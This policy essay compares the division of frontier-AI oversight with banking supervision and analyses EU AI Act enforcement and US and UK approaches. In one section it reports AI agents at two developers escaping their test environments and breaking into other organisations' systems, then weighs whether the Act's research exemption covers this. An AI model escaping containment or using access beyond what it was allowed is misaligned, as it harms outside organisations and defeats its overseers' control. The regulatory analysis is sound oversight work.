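# Dividing oversight of frontier AI between model supervisors and application regulators: what banking supervision shows

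## The AI supply chain and the banking group: what has to be divided

A foundation model is an AI model that one company trains for many tasks and other companies build products on. EU law calls it a general-purpose AI model. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models at the time. Few companies can afford to train one. Thousands of others turn such models into products for banks, hospitals, schools and public offices, often outside the country where the model's developer has its head office.

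Governments have to decide which authority is responsible for how such a model behaves. One answer is a model supervisor, a central authority that oversees foundation models or the companies that develop them. Another is to leave the work to national authorities and to sector regulators, each of which oversees one field, such as finance or medicines, including the AI used in it. A third is to combine the two under a lead authority. Bank supervisors have faced a related problem since the 1970s, when they began to divide the oversight of banks that operate in several countries. Their agreements and failures since then can be used to test the three answers.

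### A refused loan and the companies behind it

Suppose a Polish software firm is a customer of an American developer, a company that trains a foundation model and releases it or sells access to it. The firm uses the model to build a lending assistant, which reads a loan application, looks up the applicant's credit record and recommends a decision. This makes the firm a downstream provider, a company that builds a product on a developer's model, with or without modifying the model. An Irish bank buys the assistant for its loan officers, which makes the bank a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI product in its own work. A man who moved to Cork eighteen months ago applies for a car loan, and the bank turns him down.

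The labels vary. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the bank is the deployer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the firm in the middle. It calls the bank a professional user and the applicant the recipient, who experiences the result but has no part in producing it.

Of the three companies, the developer makes the most decisions. It chooses the training data, trains the model, decides which requests the model should refuse, and later updates the model or withdraws it. It also writes the terms of access, which can affect companies and users far down the chain. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* attaches extra requirements to uses with an elevated risk of harm to individuals, and a team at the company monitors use to enforce them. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* bars users of the company's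 agent from automating credit decisions without human involvement. If the developer in the example had such a term, a private contract written in the United States would affect how a loan officer in Cork works.

The developer observes less than it controls. It has its own test results and, when customers reach the model through its servers, a record of the traffic. It does not learn whether the bank followed a recommendation or whether the borrower repaid. Reed and colleagues make the general point that developers understand their models' limitations and known failure modes but do not know how others will use the models.

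The Polish firm fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case old loan files. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) treats fine-tuning as joint production, in which the developer supplies the base model and computing power while the downstream firm supplies data and knowledge of the field. The Polish firm also chooses the assistant's tools, such as the connection to a credit register, and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before it sees any loan application. Other companies in the chain can add instructions too. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation can see only its own contribution, although the combined instructions shape the output. The Polish firm may therefore be testing its product without having read all the instructions that affect it.

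The bank decides which loans go through the assistant and how closely an officer must check each recommendation, and it adds its lending policy to the instructions. Human review is the control closest to the applicant, but it may be weaker than it looks. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that reviewers will stop exercising independent judgment and approve whatever the system suggests. Unlike either supplier, the bank knows its borrowers and finds out which loans go bad, but it sees much less of what happens upstream. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of the parties to AI supply chains, this is often true of companies that face the public.

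The applicant controls no part of the supply chain and sees only a refusal, perhaps with reasons, which may be poor. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Supply Chains*, through formal analysis and experiments, that explanations of an AI decision become less faithful as the chain behind it grows longer and wider.

Suppose the bank notices that the assistant turns down too many people who have lived in Ireland for less than two years. The cause could be the developer's training data, the Polish firm's loan files, if these contain few recent arrivals, or a line in the bank's own policy that treats a short credit history as a warning. Or the developer may have updated the model last month, and the new version may apply that line more strictly. Hopkins and colleagues compare such a model to a blended soup rather than a Lego structure, because it is hard to tell from the finished model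 which input caused which behaviour. They add that a company further down the supply chain may be unable to reverse a change made further up without switching suppliers.

Asking the suppliers may not help the bank much. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why risks stay hidden from the regulated firm at the end of the chain. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons; a supplier may not know that it has created a risk; and some risks arise only when one company's component is combined with another's, so nobody could have observed them earlier. They conclude that placing the whole regulatory burden on any one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. The bank remains the primary responsible party in their scheme, but their conclusion implies that some authority needs a way to reach the other two companies.

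Real chains are larger than this one. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They count one organisation as upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI activities. They describe resources and control as concentrated at the top of the chain, while use and risk expand at the bottom. Their map cannot establish how strong that concentration is, because the search started from 36 model providers and coverage is densest around them, and because private deals leave no public trace. Those missing deals also mean that an authority relying on public documents would not know every product that depends on a given model.

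### How supervisors share an international bank

Banking became international faster than bank supervision did. American banks had 131 branches abroad in 1960 and nearly 800 in 1980, according to *International Coordination of Bank Supervision* (1986), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Supervisors at the time still concentrated on domestic business and had little contact with one another.

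A bank in Milan that wants to do business in Dublin can open a branch or set up a subsidiary. A branch is legally part of the Milan bank, which owes the branch's debts. A subsidiary is a separate company under Irish law with its own capital, and the Milan bank, its parent, owns all or most of it. If the subsidiary fails, the parent may rescue it to protect its own reputation, but the law doesn't require it to lose more than it invested. The parent and the companies it owns form a banking group.

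The home supervisor is the authority in the country where the group's parent company is based, here Italy. A host supervisor is the authority in another country where the group operates, here Ireland. Either can carry out solo supervision, which is oversight of a single company. The home supervisor also carries out consolidated supervision, which is oversight of the group as a whole and supplements the oversight of each company in it.

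The second kind is necessary because adding up the companies' separate accounts can count the same capital twice. Suppose the Milan bank raises €10 million from its shareholders and puts €8 million of that into the Dublin subsidiary as capital. The two companies then report a total of €18 million of capital, but outside investors supplied only €10 million, and only that amount can absorb the group's losses. A supervisor who consolidates the accounts adds up everything the group's companies own and owe, cancels their positions in one another, and gets the correct figure of €10 million.

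The rules on which supervisor does what came out of two failures. *The Basel Committee, Basel I and Basel II* (2007) recounts that in 1974 the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, which then failed to deliver the dollars it owed in foreign-exchange deals. The central bank governors of the leading industrial countries responded by founding what is now the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum for national supervisors. In 1975 the Committee issued a paper that became known as the Concordat. According to the *History of the Basel Committee*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, which houses the Committee, the paper's aims were that "no banking establishment would escape supervision" and that supervision would be adequate.

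The first Concordat divided supervision by type of office and type of risk. The host supervisor was mainly responsible for liquidity, the ability to pay debts as they fall due, because a foreign office manages its cash under local rules and in local markets. Responsibility for solvency, the long-term ability to cover all debts, went to the home supervisor for branches and to the host supervisor for subsidiaries. GAO notes that the paper was not published until 1981, and that it described the danger of gaps between national definitions of a bank but gave supervisors no specific steps to close them.

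Such a gap was exposed in 1982, when Banco Ambrosiano, an Italian bank, failed together with a Luxembourg subsidiary that neither country supervised because it was technically a holding company, not a bank. The Basel Committee published its revision within a year as *Principles for the Supervision of Banks’ Foreign Establishments* (1983). It kept the two basic principles but gave home supervisors more to do. Home and host supervisors became jointly responsible for the solvency of subsidiaries. Home supervisors were also to monitor the risks and capital of the whole group, and to ensure that any intermediate holding companies were adequately supervised or else refuse to let the bank operate them.

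The 1983 text also set out what each supervisor should do if the other's oversight was inadequate. A home supervisor that finds the host's oversight inadequate should extend its own as far as practicable, or be prepared to discourage the bank from keeping the office. A host supervisor with doubts about the home country's supervision should discourage or forbid the office, or attach conditions to its business. The Committee called the duties of the two authorities "both complementary and overlapping", so it accepted some double coverage. The principles were recommendations without legal force, which members undertook to work towards. The Committee turned some of them into minimum standards only in 1992, after the collapse of the bank BCCI.

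*Regulatory Cooperation on Cross-Border Banking* (Beck, 2016) gives the usual rule of thumb for this scheme, which is that the host supervisor oversees subsidiaries and the home supervisor oversees branches. The rule is useful, but it omits the home supervisor's duty towards the group, which is the part of the scheme most relevant to AI developers.

The Committee's first chairman, Blunden (1977), in *International co-operation in banking supervision*, thought it impossible to replace shared supervision with a single international supervisor who could see everything. He called bank supervision "a jealously guarded national prerogative" and could not foresee the political commitment needed to place it under an international authority. He also thought national differences justified different methods. Britain had fewer than ten large domestic deposit banks, while the United States had 14,000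 deposit banks, each confined to a state or a smaller area, and he considered it foolish to impose one system on both.

Supervisors therefore rely on cooperation. A supervisory college is a standing arrangement through which the home and host supervisors of a banking group share information and coordinate. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory colleges* (2026), colleges are generally not meant to take decisions. A host country that does not want to depend on cooperation can use ring-fencing, which requires a bank to keep capital or liquid assets inside that country. Some hosts imposed a mild version on foreign branches in the 1970s by requiring a minimum local investment. Ring-fencing gives only partial protection. Beck points out that risks can still arise from shared operations, even when the companies of a group treat one another as outsiders.

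All of these arrangements reflect a worry about supervisory arbitrage, the practice of moving an activity to wherever oversight is weakest. GAO described the result as a "competition in laxity," in which banks open offices where the rules are loose and supervisors at home, seeing business leave, relax their own. Consolidated supervision reduces this incentive because the home country's standards also apply to the bank's operations abroad.

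### Division by layer and division by territory

Oversight of AI can be divided by layer and by territory, and debates often treat these as a single choice. Under division by layer, one authority oversees the model's developer and others oversee the applications and their users. Under division by territory, a home authority shares oversight with one or more host authorities in other countries. A government can choose one without the other. For example, it could set up a single national agency for both models and applications and still have to deal with foreign developers as a host.

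The lending case involves both. At the model layer, the United States is the developer's home and the EU is a host. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, therefore resembles a central authority from Ireland's perspective and a host authority from the US perspective. At the application layer, Poland is the home of the lending assistant and Ireland is a host. Both countries have market surveillance authorities, which enforce the AI Act for AI products on their national markets. The bank's financial regulator also has an interest as a sector regulator, because it is responsible for supervising the bank's lending whatever software the bank uses.

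Confusing the two choices leads to bad arguments. If only the developer could correct the assistant's treatment of recent arrivals, that would be a reason to have a model supervisor with power over the developer, but not a reason for that supervisor to be American. Likewise, differences between Irish and Polish lending are a reason to keep authorities close to the loan, but they don't show whether those authorities could get a model changed.

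The Concordat mainly divides oversight by territory. Home and host supervisors both oversee banking, and differ over which of them is responsible for which part. The Concordat's record therefore applies most directly to such divisions, and only by analogy to dividing oversight by layer. Banco Ambrosiano is a partial exception, because the Luxembourg company escaped supervision through its legal category as well as its location. The 1983 revision accordingly called for bank supervisors to liaise, where possible, with the authorities responsible for a group's non-bank companies, which is closer to what a model supervisor and a financial regulator would have to do.

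The table pairs the banking roles with their nearest counterparts in AI.

| Banking | Nearest counterpart in AI | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Parent bank | Developer | Doubtful: a parent owns its subsidiaries, while a developer usually has only a contract with its customers |
| Branch | The developer's own product, offered abroad | Fairly close: one company answers for both |
| Subsidiary | Downstream provider | Doubtful: the provider is independent and may buy from several developers |
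| Home supervisor | Authority in the developer's own country | Close as to territory |
| Host supervisor | AI Office for the American model; Irish authorities for the Polish assistant | Doubtful: one banking role covers two layers of AI |
| Consolidated supervision | Oversight of a developer together with the uses of its model | Doubtful: a group has consolidated accounts, and a model's uses have no equivalent |
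| Supervisory college | Standing group of model supervisors, sector regulators and national authorities | Fairly close, though its members would oversee different kinds of company |
| Ring-fencing | Local conditions on access to a model | Doubtful: a country can hold capital in reserve, but not good behaviour |
| Supervisory arbitrage | Moving development or sales to a country with weak oversight | Close |

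## Who oversees models and applications under the law in 2026

Under European Union law, the European Commission oversees foundation models, and national authorities oversee most of the products that companies build on them. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, put the Commission's AI Office in sole charge of most products that come from the same company as the model inside them. The earlier provision let the AI Office supervise such products but did not make that power exclusive. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the AI Act with the changes marked, shows both versions.

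### Models: the Commission alone

Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties of companies that develop general-purpose AI models, and the Commission must entrust that work to the AI Office. A national market surveillance authority therefore can't fine a developer for neglecting these duties or order it to meet them, but the authority can ask the Commission to act if it needs that help to do its own job.

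Developers in general must document their models and give downstream providers the information they need to build on them. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also test and secure them, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

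The AI Office's powers increase in steps, starting with the power to demand documents. If the documents are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model. To do so, it can request the source code or access through the developer's servers, and it can bring in outside experts. Finally, the Commission can call on the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

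A downstream provider, such as the Polish software firm in the lending example, has a statutory right to complain to the AI Office about a developer. The Irish bank, as a deployer, has only the general right to complain to a market surveillance authority, which could then ask the Commission to act. A panel of independent experts can also alert the AI Office to a risk. The panel has 60 members and advises national authorities too, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

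### Products: who made the model matters

The amended Article 75 gives the AI Office sole authority over two groups of products. The first is products whose model and application come from the same provider, or from providers in the same undertaking (EU law's term for a business that may include several companies). The second is AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine, a category the EU's Digital Services Act reserves for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

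The law makes exceptions to the same-provider rule, and national authorities keep:

- products that fall under the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery;
- AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as water, gas and electricity supply;
- AI provided by law enforcement authorities, border management authorities and financial institutions;
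- AI used in the administration of justice.

A recital to the regulation gives existing sectoral supervision as the main reason for the exceptions. The exception for police, border authorities and financial institutions applies only "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", and Article 74(6) covers only financial institutions. Read strictly, this condition would leave police and border authorities with no exception, which can't be what the legislators intended. None of the exceptions applies to AI in very large platforms, at least on the wording of the article.

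The AI Office has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority over the products in its charge, and some more specific ones. It can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve data. It can also accept a company's commitments and make them binding. A company that resists may have to pay a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. A national court that authorises an inspection may check whether it is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether it is necessary. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can review the legality of the AI Office's decision.

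The right of entry covers premises "located in the Union". An inspector from Brussels has the right to enter an American developer's Dublin office but not its headquarters, where the company may have trained the model and may keep its internal test results. To get information held there, the AI Office depends on written requests, remote access and the threat of a fine. Bank supervisors in host countries had the same difficulty when the parent bank was abroad.

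### Three lending tools on one model

Suppose the Irish bank is choosing between three tools that assess a person's creditworthiness, all running on the same American model. The AI Act classes this use as high-risk, so the same product requirements will apply to each tool.

The American developer provides both the first tool and its underlying model, so the AI Office oversees it in both capacities. The exception for finance doesn't put the tool under Irish oversight, because it covers tools that financial institutions provide, and this bank is only buying one. Irish authorities still supervise the bank's own conduct, because the AI Office's exclusive competence extends to a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. For high-risk AI that a bank uses in its financial services, Article 74(6) makes the national financial supervisor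 (in Ireland, the central bank) the market surveillance authority, unless the country designates another one and ensures coordination.

The Polish firm sells the second tool. The AI Office still oversees the American developer's model duties, but it has no exclusive competence over the assistant, because an independent company made it. National authorities oversee the assistant. Since a bank uses it to lend, Article 74(6) again points to the Irish financial supervisor, which would examine a foreign software company that it doesn't license.

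The bank builds the third tool itself, by buying access to the American model and adding its own loan data. This makes it both provider and deployer, and its financial supervisor oversees it in both roles. If the bank had also trained the model, the exception for financial institutions would matter, because without that exception the same-provider rule would make the AI Office the supervisor of the bank's credit scoring.

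| Who makes the lending tool | Oversight of the model | Oversight of the tool's maker | Oversight of the bank's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American developer | AI Office | AI Office | Irish financial supervisor |
| The independent Polish firm | AI Office | National authorities, in this case the financial supervisor | Irish financial supervisor |
| The bank | AI Office | Irish financial supervisor | Irish financial supervisor |

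If the American developer bought the Polish firm, the two companies would become one undertaking, and the AI Office would take over supervision of the assistant's maker. The assistant's code, its users and the applicants it affects would all stay the same. If the developer later sold the firm, supervision would return to national authorities. Ownership therefore determines who supervises the maker of a lending tool. Function still matters for some other tools, because one that controls a water supply stays with national authorities whoever owns it.

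One argument for this rule is that when the same company makes both the model and the product, a single authority can trace a fault through both without another authority's help. Like consolidated supervision of a banking group, the rule follows the boundaries of the business. But the worst difficulties in the lending example arose where the companies were independent of one another, and the amended law leaves responsibility divided in those cases.

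### How the authorities are meant to work together

Suppose the Irish supervisor suspects that a lending tool is turning down recent arrivals unfairly. If the Polish firm made the tool, the supervisor can investigate directly by asking the firm for documents and for the data used to train and test the tool. It may then need information about the underlying model that the firm doesn't have and the developer won't provide. Under Article 75(3), if the supervisor has made all appropriate efforts to get this information, it can send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which must obtain the information and supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The supervisor may not know enough about the model to dispute the AI Office's choice.

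If the American developer made the tool, the Irish supervisor can't investigate the developer itself. The supervisor must send the AI Office a request through Ireland's single point of contact, the national body that handles communication under the Act. The request must name the company, describe the facts, identify the provisions the company may have broken and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the suspicion. The AI Office then has four months to announce whether it intends to use its powers, or to explain why it won't. If it acts, it must report major developments and the outcome to the single point of contact, but the article sets no deadline for finishing.

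The two procedures do different things, so their deadlines aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the Irish supervisor could have the model information for its own investigation of the Polish tool three months before it learned whether anybody would investigate the American tool. It may also find it hard to collect the evidence it must put in its request, because its powers extend to the bank but not to the tool's maker.

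The AI Office has to tell other authorities less than they have to tell it. Before restricting, withdrawing or recalling a product on a national market, it must notify that country's market surveillance authority. It must consult other authorities only "where appropriate", and none of them has a veto. Article 93, under which the Commission can have a whole model withdrawn, contains no similar duty. When measures against a model follow an alert from the scientific panel, the Act does require the AI Office to inform the European AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives. Withdrawing a model could disable the Polish assistant, the bank's home-made tool and many other products on the same day. A financial supervisor would want to know beforehand, because its banks would need replacements.

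Reports of serious incidents also take different routes. The maker of a high-risk product normally reports to the authority of the country where the incident happened, within 15 days in most cases, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident is widespread or has disrupted critical infrastructure. If the AI Office oversees the product, the maker reports to the AI Office, which must then pass the information to the authority of the country where the maker or its legal representative is based. For example, if an American developer with a representative in Paris made such a product, its report about harm in Cork would go to the AI Office in Brussels and then to the French authority.

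The Irish supervisor might still hear of it from the bank, since the Act separately requires deployers that identify a serious incident to inform the authorities. Supervisors in other countries where banks use the same tool would depend on the AI Office or the French authority to tell them, and the new paragraph on incident reports doesn't require either to do so.

The amended Article 77 gives bodies that enforce equality law indirect access to documents on AI systems. An Irish equality body, for example, requests the documents on a lending tool from the market surveillance authority, which must ask the provider or deployer for them if necessary. The equality body can still ask a company directly where other laws give it that power. A borrower who is refused a loan may also ask the bank to explain the tool's role in the decision.

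The law also limits how authorities may use the information they hold. Information the AI Office collects under its new powers over products may be used "only for the purpose of this Regulation". An Irish official who received it as a market surveillance authority could apparently not use it to decide how much capital a bank should hold, even though the same institution does both jobs. For very large platforms, the restriction applies within the Commission. According to a recital of the European Union's amending regulation, information obtained under the AI Act may be used to enforce the Digital Services Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees.

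If national authorities collect information about banks that may interest the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, they should report it without delay. The AI Act has no such provision for telling the AI Office what a financial supervisor has learned about a model during ordinary bank supervision, although there are general duties to cooperate.

### What has happened since August 2026

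Oversight began with models, whose developers have had duties since August 2025. For the first year, according to the European Commission, the AI Office received information and held technical discussions with developers but could not enforce those duties. It gained that power on 2 August 2026. Eight days later, an implementing regulation came into force that sets out the procedure for evaluating models and imposing fines. Its contents include the technical means of access to a model and the selection of independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

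On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those with systemic-risk models. The requests were headed "Simple request for information", but under Article 91 developers have to supply what the Commission asks for. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that he had found the AI Office very cooperative until then. He reads the requests as a sign that it now expects developers to have their documents ready. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and separate channels for whistleblowers and downstream providers.

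Member states are well behind in setting up oversight of applications. They were supposed to designate their authorities by August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had a single point of contact. Without one, a national authority has no proper way to send the AI Office the request that starts the four-month period. The EU's legislators cited these delays, along with missing technical standards, when they postponed the duties for high-risk AI. The duties for uses such as lending, which were due to apply in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028.

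The postponement also affects supervisors. The 30-day procedure, the makers' incident reports and the financial supervisor's role under Article 74(6) all concern high-risk AI, so they will have little effect on lending tools before December 2027. Until then the Irish supervisor has to rely mainly on banking and consumer law. Even after that date, the Act will not cover a tool that was already on the market unless its design changes significantly. The recital on this point doesn't mention a change in the underlying model. If the American developer replaces its model in 2028 and the Polish firm alters nothing, the two companies and their supervisors may disagree about whether the assistant has changed.

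Staffing is a constraint even at the centre. Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge, told the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had more than 40 of the AI Office's roughly 140 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The two counts may not cover the same staff. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance have 71 people between them, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027.

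That would make about 111, if the Commission fills every post. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The article also describes a shortage of independent evaluators qualified to test frontier models. Pour Demain made its recommendation before the amending regulation added products to the AI Office's work. The regulation requires that the AI Office have adequate resources, but subject to the ordinary budget procedure. It also lets the AI Office recover its costs from companies that break the rules.

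### The agent incidents and the research exemption

The first serious test of these powers concerns events that happened before any product reached a customer. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Virkkunen said in October that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October.

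Formal proceedings may follow in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. In early December, the Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisation based in the EU.

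Whether the AI Act applies to the incidents is in dispute. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Some lawyers conclude that the incidents fall outside the Act because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources disagree and say the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research.

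The text gives the Commission a few arguments against applying the exclusion. The exclusion ends once a model is on the market, and Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models was the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, the exclusion would not cover tests of it. Article 55 also requires developers of systemic-risk models to address risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use, and that duty would be hard to meet if everything inside the laboratory were exempt. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but this argument is weaker because neither company had set out to test the agents on the real systems they acted on.

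The companies have a good argument too. The legislators chose broad words, which seem to clearly cover a model that a developer never releases. If a court accepts that, nobody would supervise such a model under the Act, however dangerous the tests. National authorities couldn't fill the gap, since there would be no product on their markets. The computer-crime laws of the countries concerned would still apply to the break-ins, but only after the damage was done, and they don't give a supervisor access to the next experiment. A similar gap left Banco Ambrosiano's Luxembourg company unsupervised.

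### The United States and the United Kingdom

The leading Western developers have their head offices in the United States, where Congress has not yet assigned their oversight to a federal authority. Some states have passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives the state no power like the Commission's to have a model withdrawn. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, places an office for frontier developers inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator.

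The main dispute in Congress is over what should happen to state AI laws. Federal proposals include the FRONTIER Act and the draft Great American AI Act, which would block state laws on AI development for three years. If it blocks only those laws, states could still regulate uses, and oversight would be divided by layer, with the federal government responsible for development. House plans from November 2026 would instead keep state laws that are stronger than the federal rules, so a developer could face a federal supervisor and several state ones at the same layer.

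Existing regulators handle most applications. If an American bank refuses a car loan, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles the applicant to reasons, whatever software the bank used, and the bank's regulator can examine its lending. Neither the Act nor the regulator's power to examine the bank gives anyone authority over the developer's model. The developers' home country has weaker formal powers over them than the EU has as a host, whereas for banking groups the home country has the stronger powers.

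The United Kingdom has gone furthest in relying on sector regulators. The government's 2023 white paper set out five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, and left regulators to apply them in their own fields under their existing powers. For banks, these regulators are the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority. The AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, studies and tests frontier models but is not a regulator. It depends on agreements with developers for access before release, and can't order a company to change a model or delay its launch.

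A British regulator that traced unfair refusals back to an American model would therefore start with the bank, which it can compel to stop using the tool. It could ask the Institute for technical advice. Financial regulators also have a more direct route to some suppliers. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, and the regulators can then make rules for the services it provides to banks and investigate those services. Unfair treatment of recent arrivals by a model would not meet that test on its own.

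## The case for one central supervisor of the developer

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) made an early case for a central supervisor, and suggested giving public authorities the power to enforce safety standards on developers of frontier AI. The idea is appealing because few companies train the most capable models, so an authority that oversees them could deal with a danger early and in one place. Deployers would meet the danger later and know less about it. Supporters disagree about what the authority should oversee and whether it should be part of the government.

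### The model, the company or the company's whole conduct

The narrowest mandate covers models. The law describes which models are powerful enough to worry about, and the authority tests each one or checks the developer's tests. A wider mandate covers companies. The law picks out developers by their size or spending and gives them ongoing duties, such as having a risk officer who reports to the board. The widest mandate covers everything a company does, including how it guards its research, vets its staff and uses models it never releases.

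If an employee of the American developer sells a secret training method to a foreign government, an authority that tests models will find nothing wrong with any of them, and one that checks standing duties may find a security plan that looks adequate. Only an authority that watches the company's daily operations has much chance of noticing that nobody follows the plan.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for entity-based regulation, in which the law starts from the company rather than the model. Their main example of the model-based alternative is SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That month OpenAI released o1, a model whose answers improve with more computing time, and a far smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan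 think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, although it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

They doubt that a better technical threshold would solve the problem. Legislators would have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computing power used to produce artificial training data. Developers could then arrange their work to stay just under the threshold. Basing coverage on dangerous behaviour would create a worse incentive, because a developer could escape regulation by not looking for such behaviour.

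Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would instead cover any company that spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Spending changes more slowly than training methods, and legislators can follow it without much technical knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks, where a failure in the company's processes can "turn a safe financial product into a high-risk one overnight". A medicine that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because its maker becomes careless. The comparison with banks works best for models that developers run on their own servers. Once a developer lets anyone download a model, it has as little control over the copies as a drug company has over pills it has sold.

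A company might try to avoid the law by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking law already has tests for companies under common control, and that this would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. Their reply is convincing as long as the authority can see the whole group's accounts. Bank supervisors achieved this only through consolidated supervision.

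They have more trouble with dangerous models that cost less to build. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivals more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). If companies can get close to the frontier for less money, a fixed spending threshold will miss some of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the largest developers would need special oversight even then, but admit that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate everyone else.

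Congress has taken up part of the idea. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, sets duties that vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But deciding which companies a law covers doesn't settle who should enforce it or how strictly. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave that open, and their scheme could involve anything from public disclosure to licences and constant inspection like those for nuclear plants.

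### Access to information and discretion

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends supervising AI developers in the way that bank supervisors oversee banks. A supervisor can obtain a company's private information without first opening an investigation, and can decide case by case how to respond to what it learns. Supervisors of an AI developer could read its internal risk assessments, sit in on meetings and question staff at any level. The law would bar any company that did not accept these terms from certain activities, such as training a very large model.

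Discretion matters because nobody knows yet which risks will prove serious. Detailed rules may soon be out of date, and strict ones could hold back useful products to prevent dangers that never appear. A supervisor can begin by spreading good safety practices from one developer to another. If evidence of danger builds up, it can delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. Wills writes that supervisors "put the public interest in-the-loop", since the company no longer decides alone whether to release a risky model.

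In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, and where the goal matters enough to outweigh the danger of giving officials so much discretion. Wills concludes that frontier developers meet this test. Wills also suggests computing power as a possible way to decide which companies to supervise, which fits badly with Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument. A computing threshold would bring back the problem of o1-mini, but a spending threshold could replace it without affecting the rest of the scheme.

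Bank supervision is most intensive at the largest banks. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Supervisors of large banks receive reports as often as daily, meet managers regularly and occasionally examine one subject in depth. Under this approach, called dedicated continuous supervision, the same officials follow one company all the time. It suits companies whose condition can worsen quickly between periodic inspections.

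It is also expensive, so it is practical only for a small number of companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier. Supervising them with teams the size of the Federal Reserve's would take 75 to 200 people. The AI Office has 71 people in its two relevant units, and they also have other work to do.

The closeness that keeps such teams well informed also exposes them to capture, in which officials come to put a company's interests before the public's. An official may hope for a much better-paid job there, or may gradually adopt the company's outlook. Since much of the work is confidential, outsiders can't easily tell when this has happened. Remedies from banking and nuclear power include moving officials to a different company every few years, making them wait before they can work for the industry, and examining the same question at several companies at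 once. But moving officials means losing the detailed knowledge that was the reason for having a dedicated team. Wills accepts that capture is a real danger, especially where companies pay so much more than governments, but does not think it defeats the case for supervision.

### From supervision to a single supervisor

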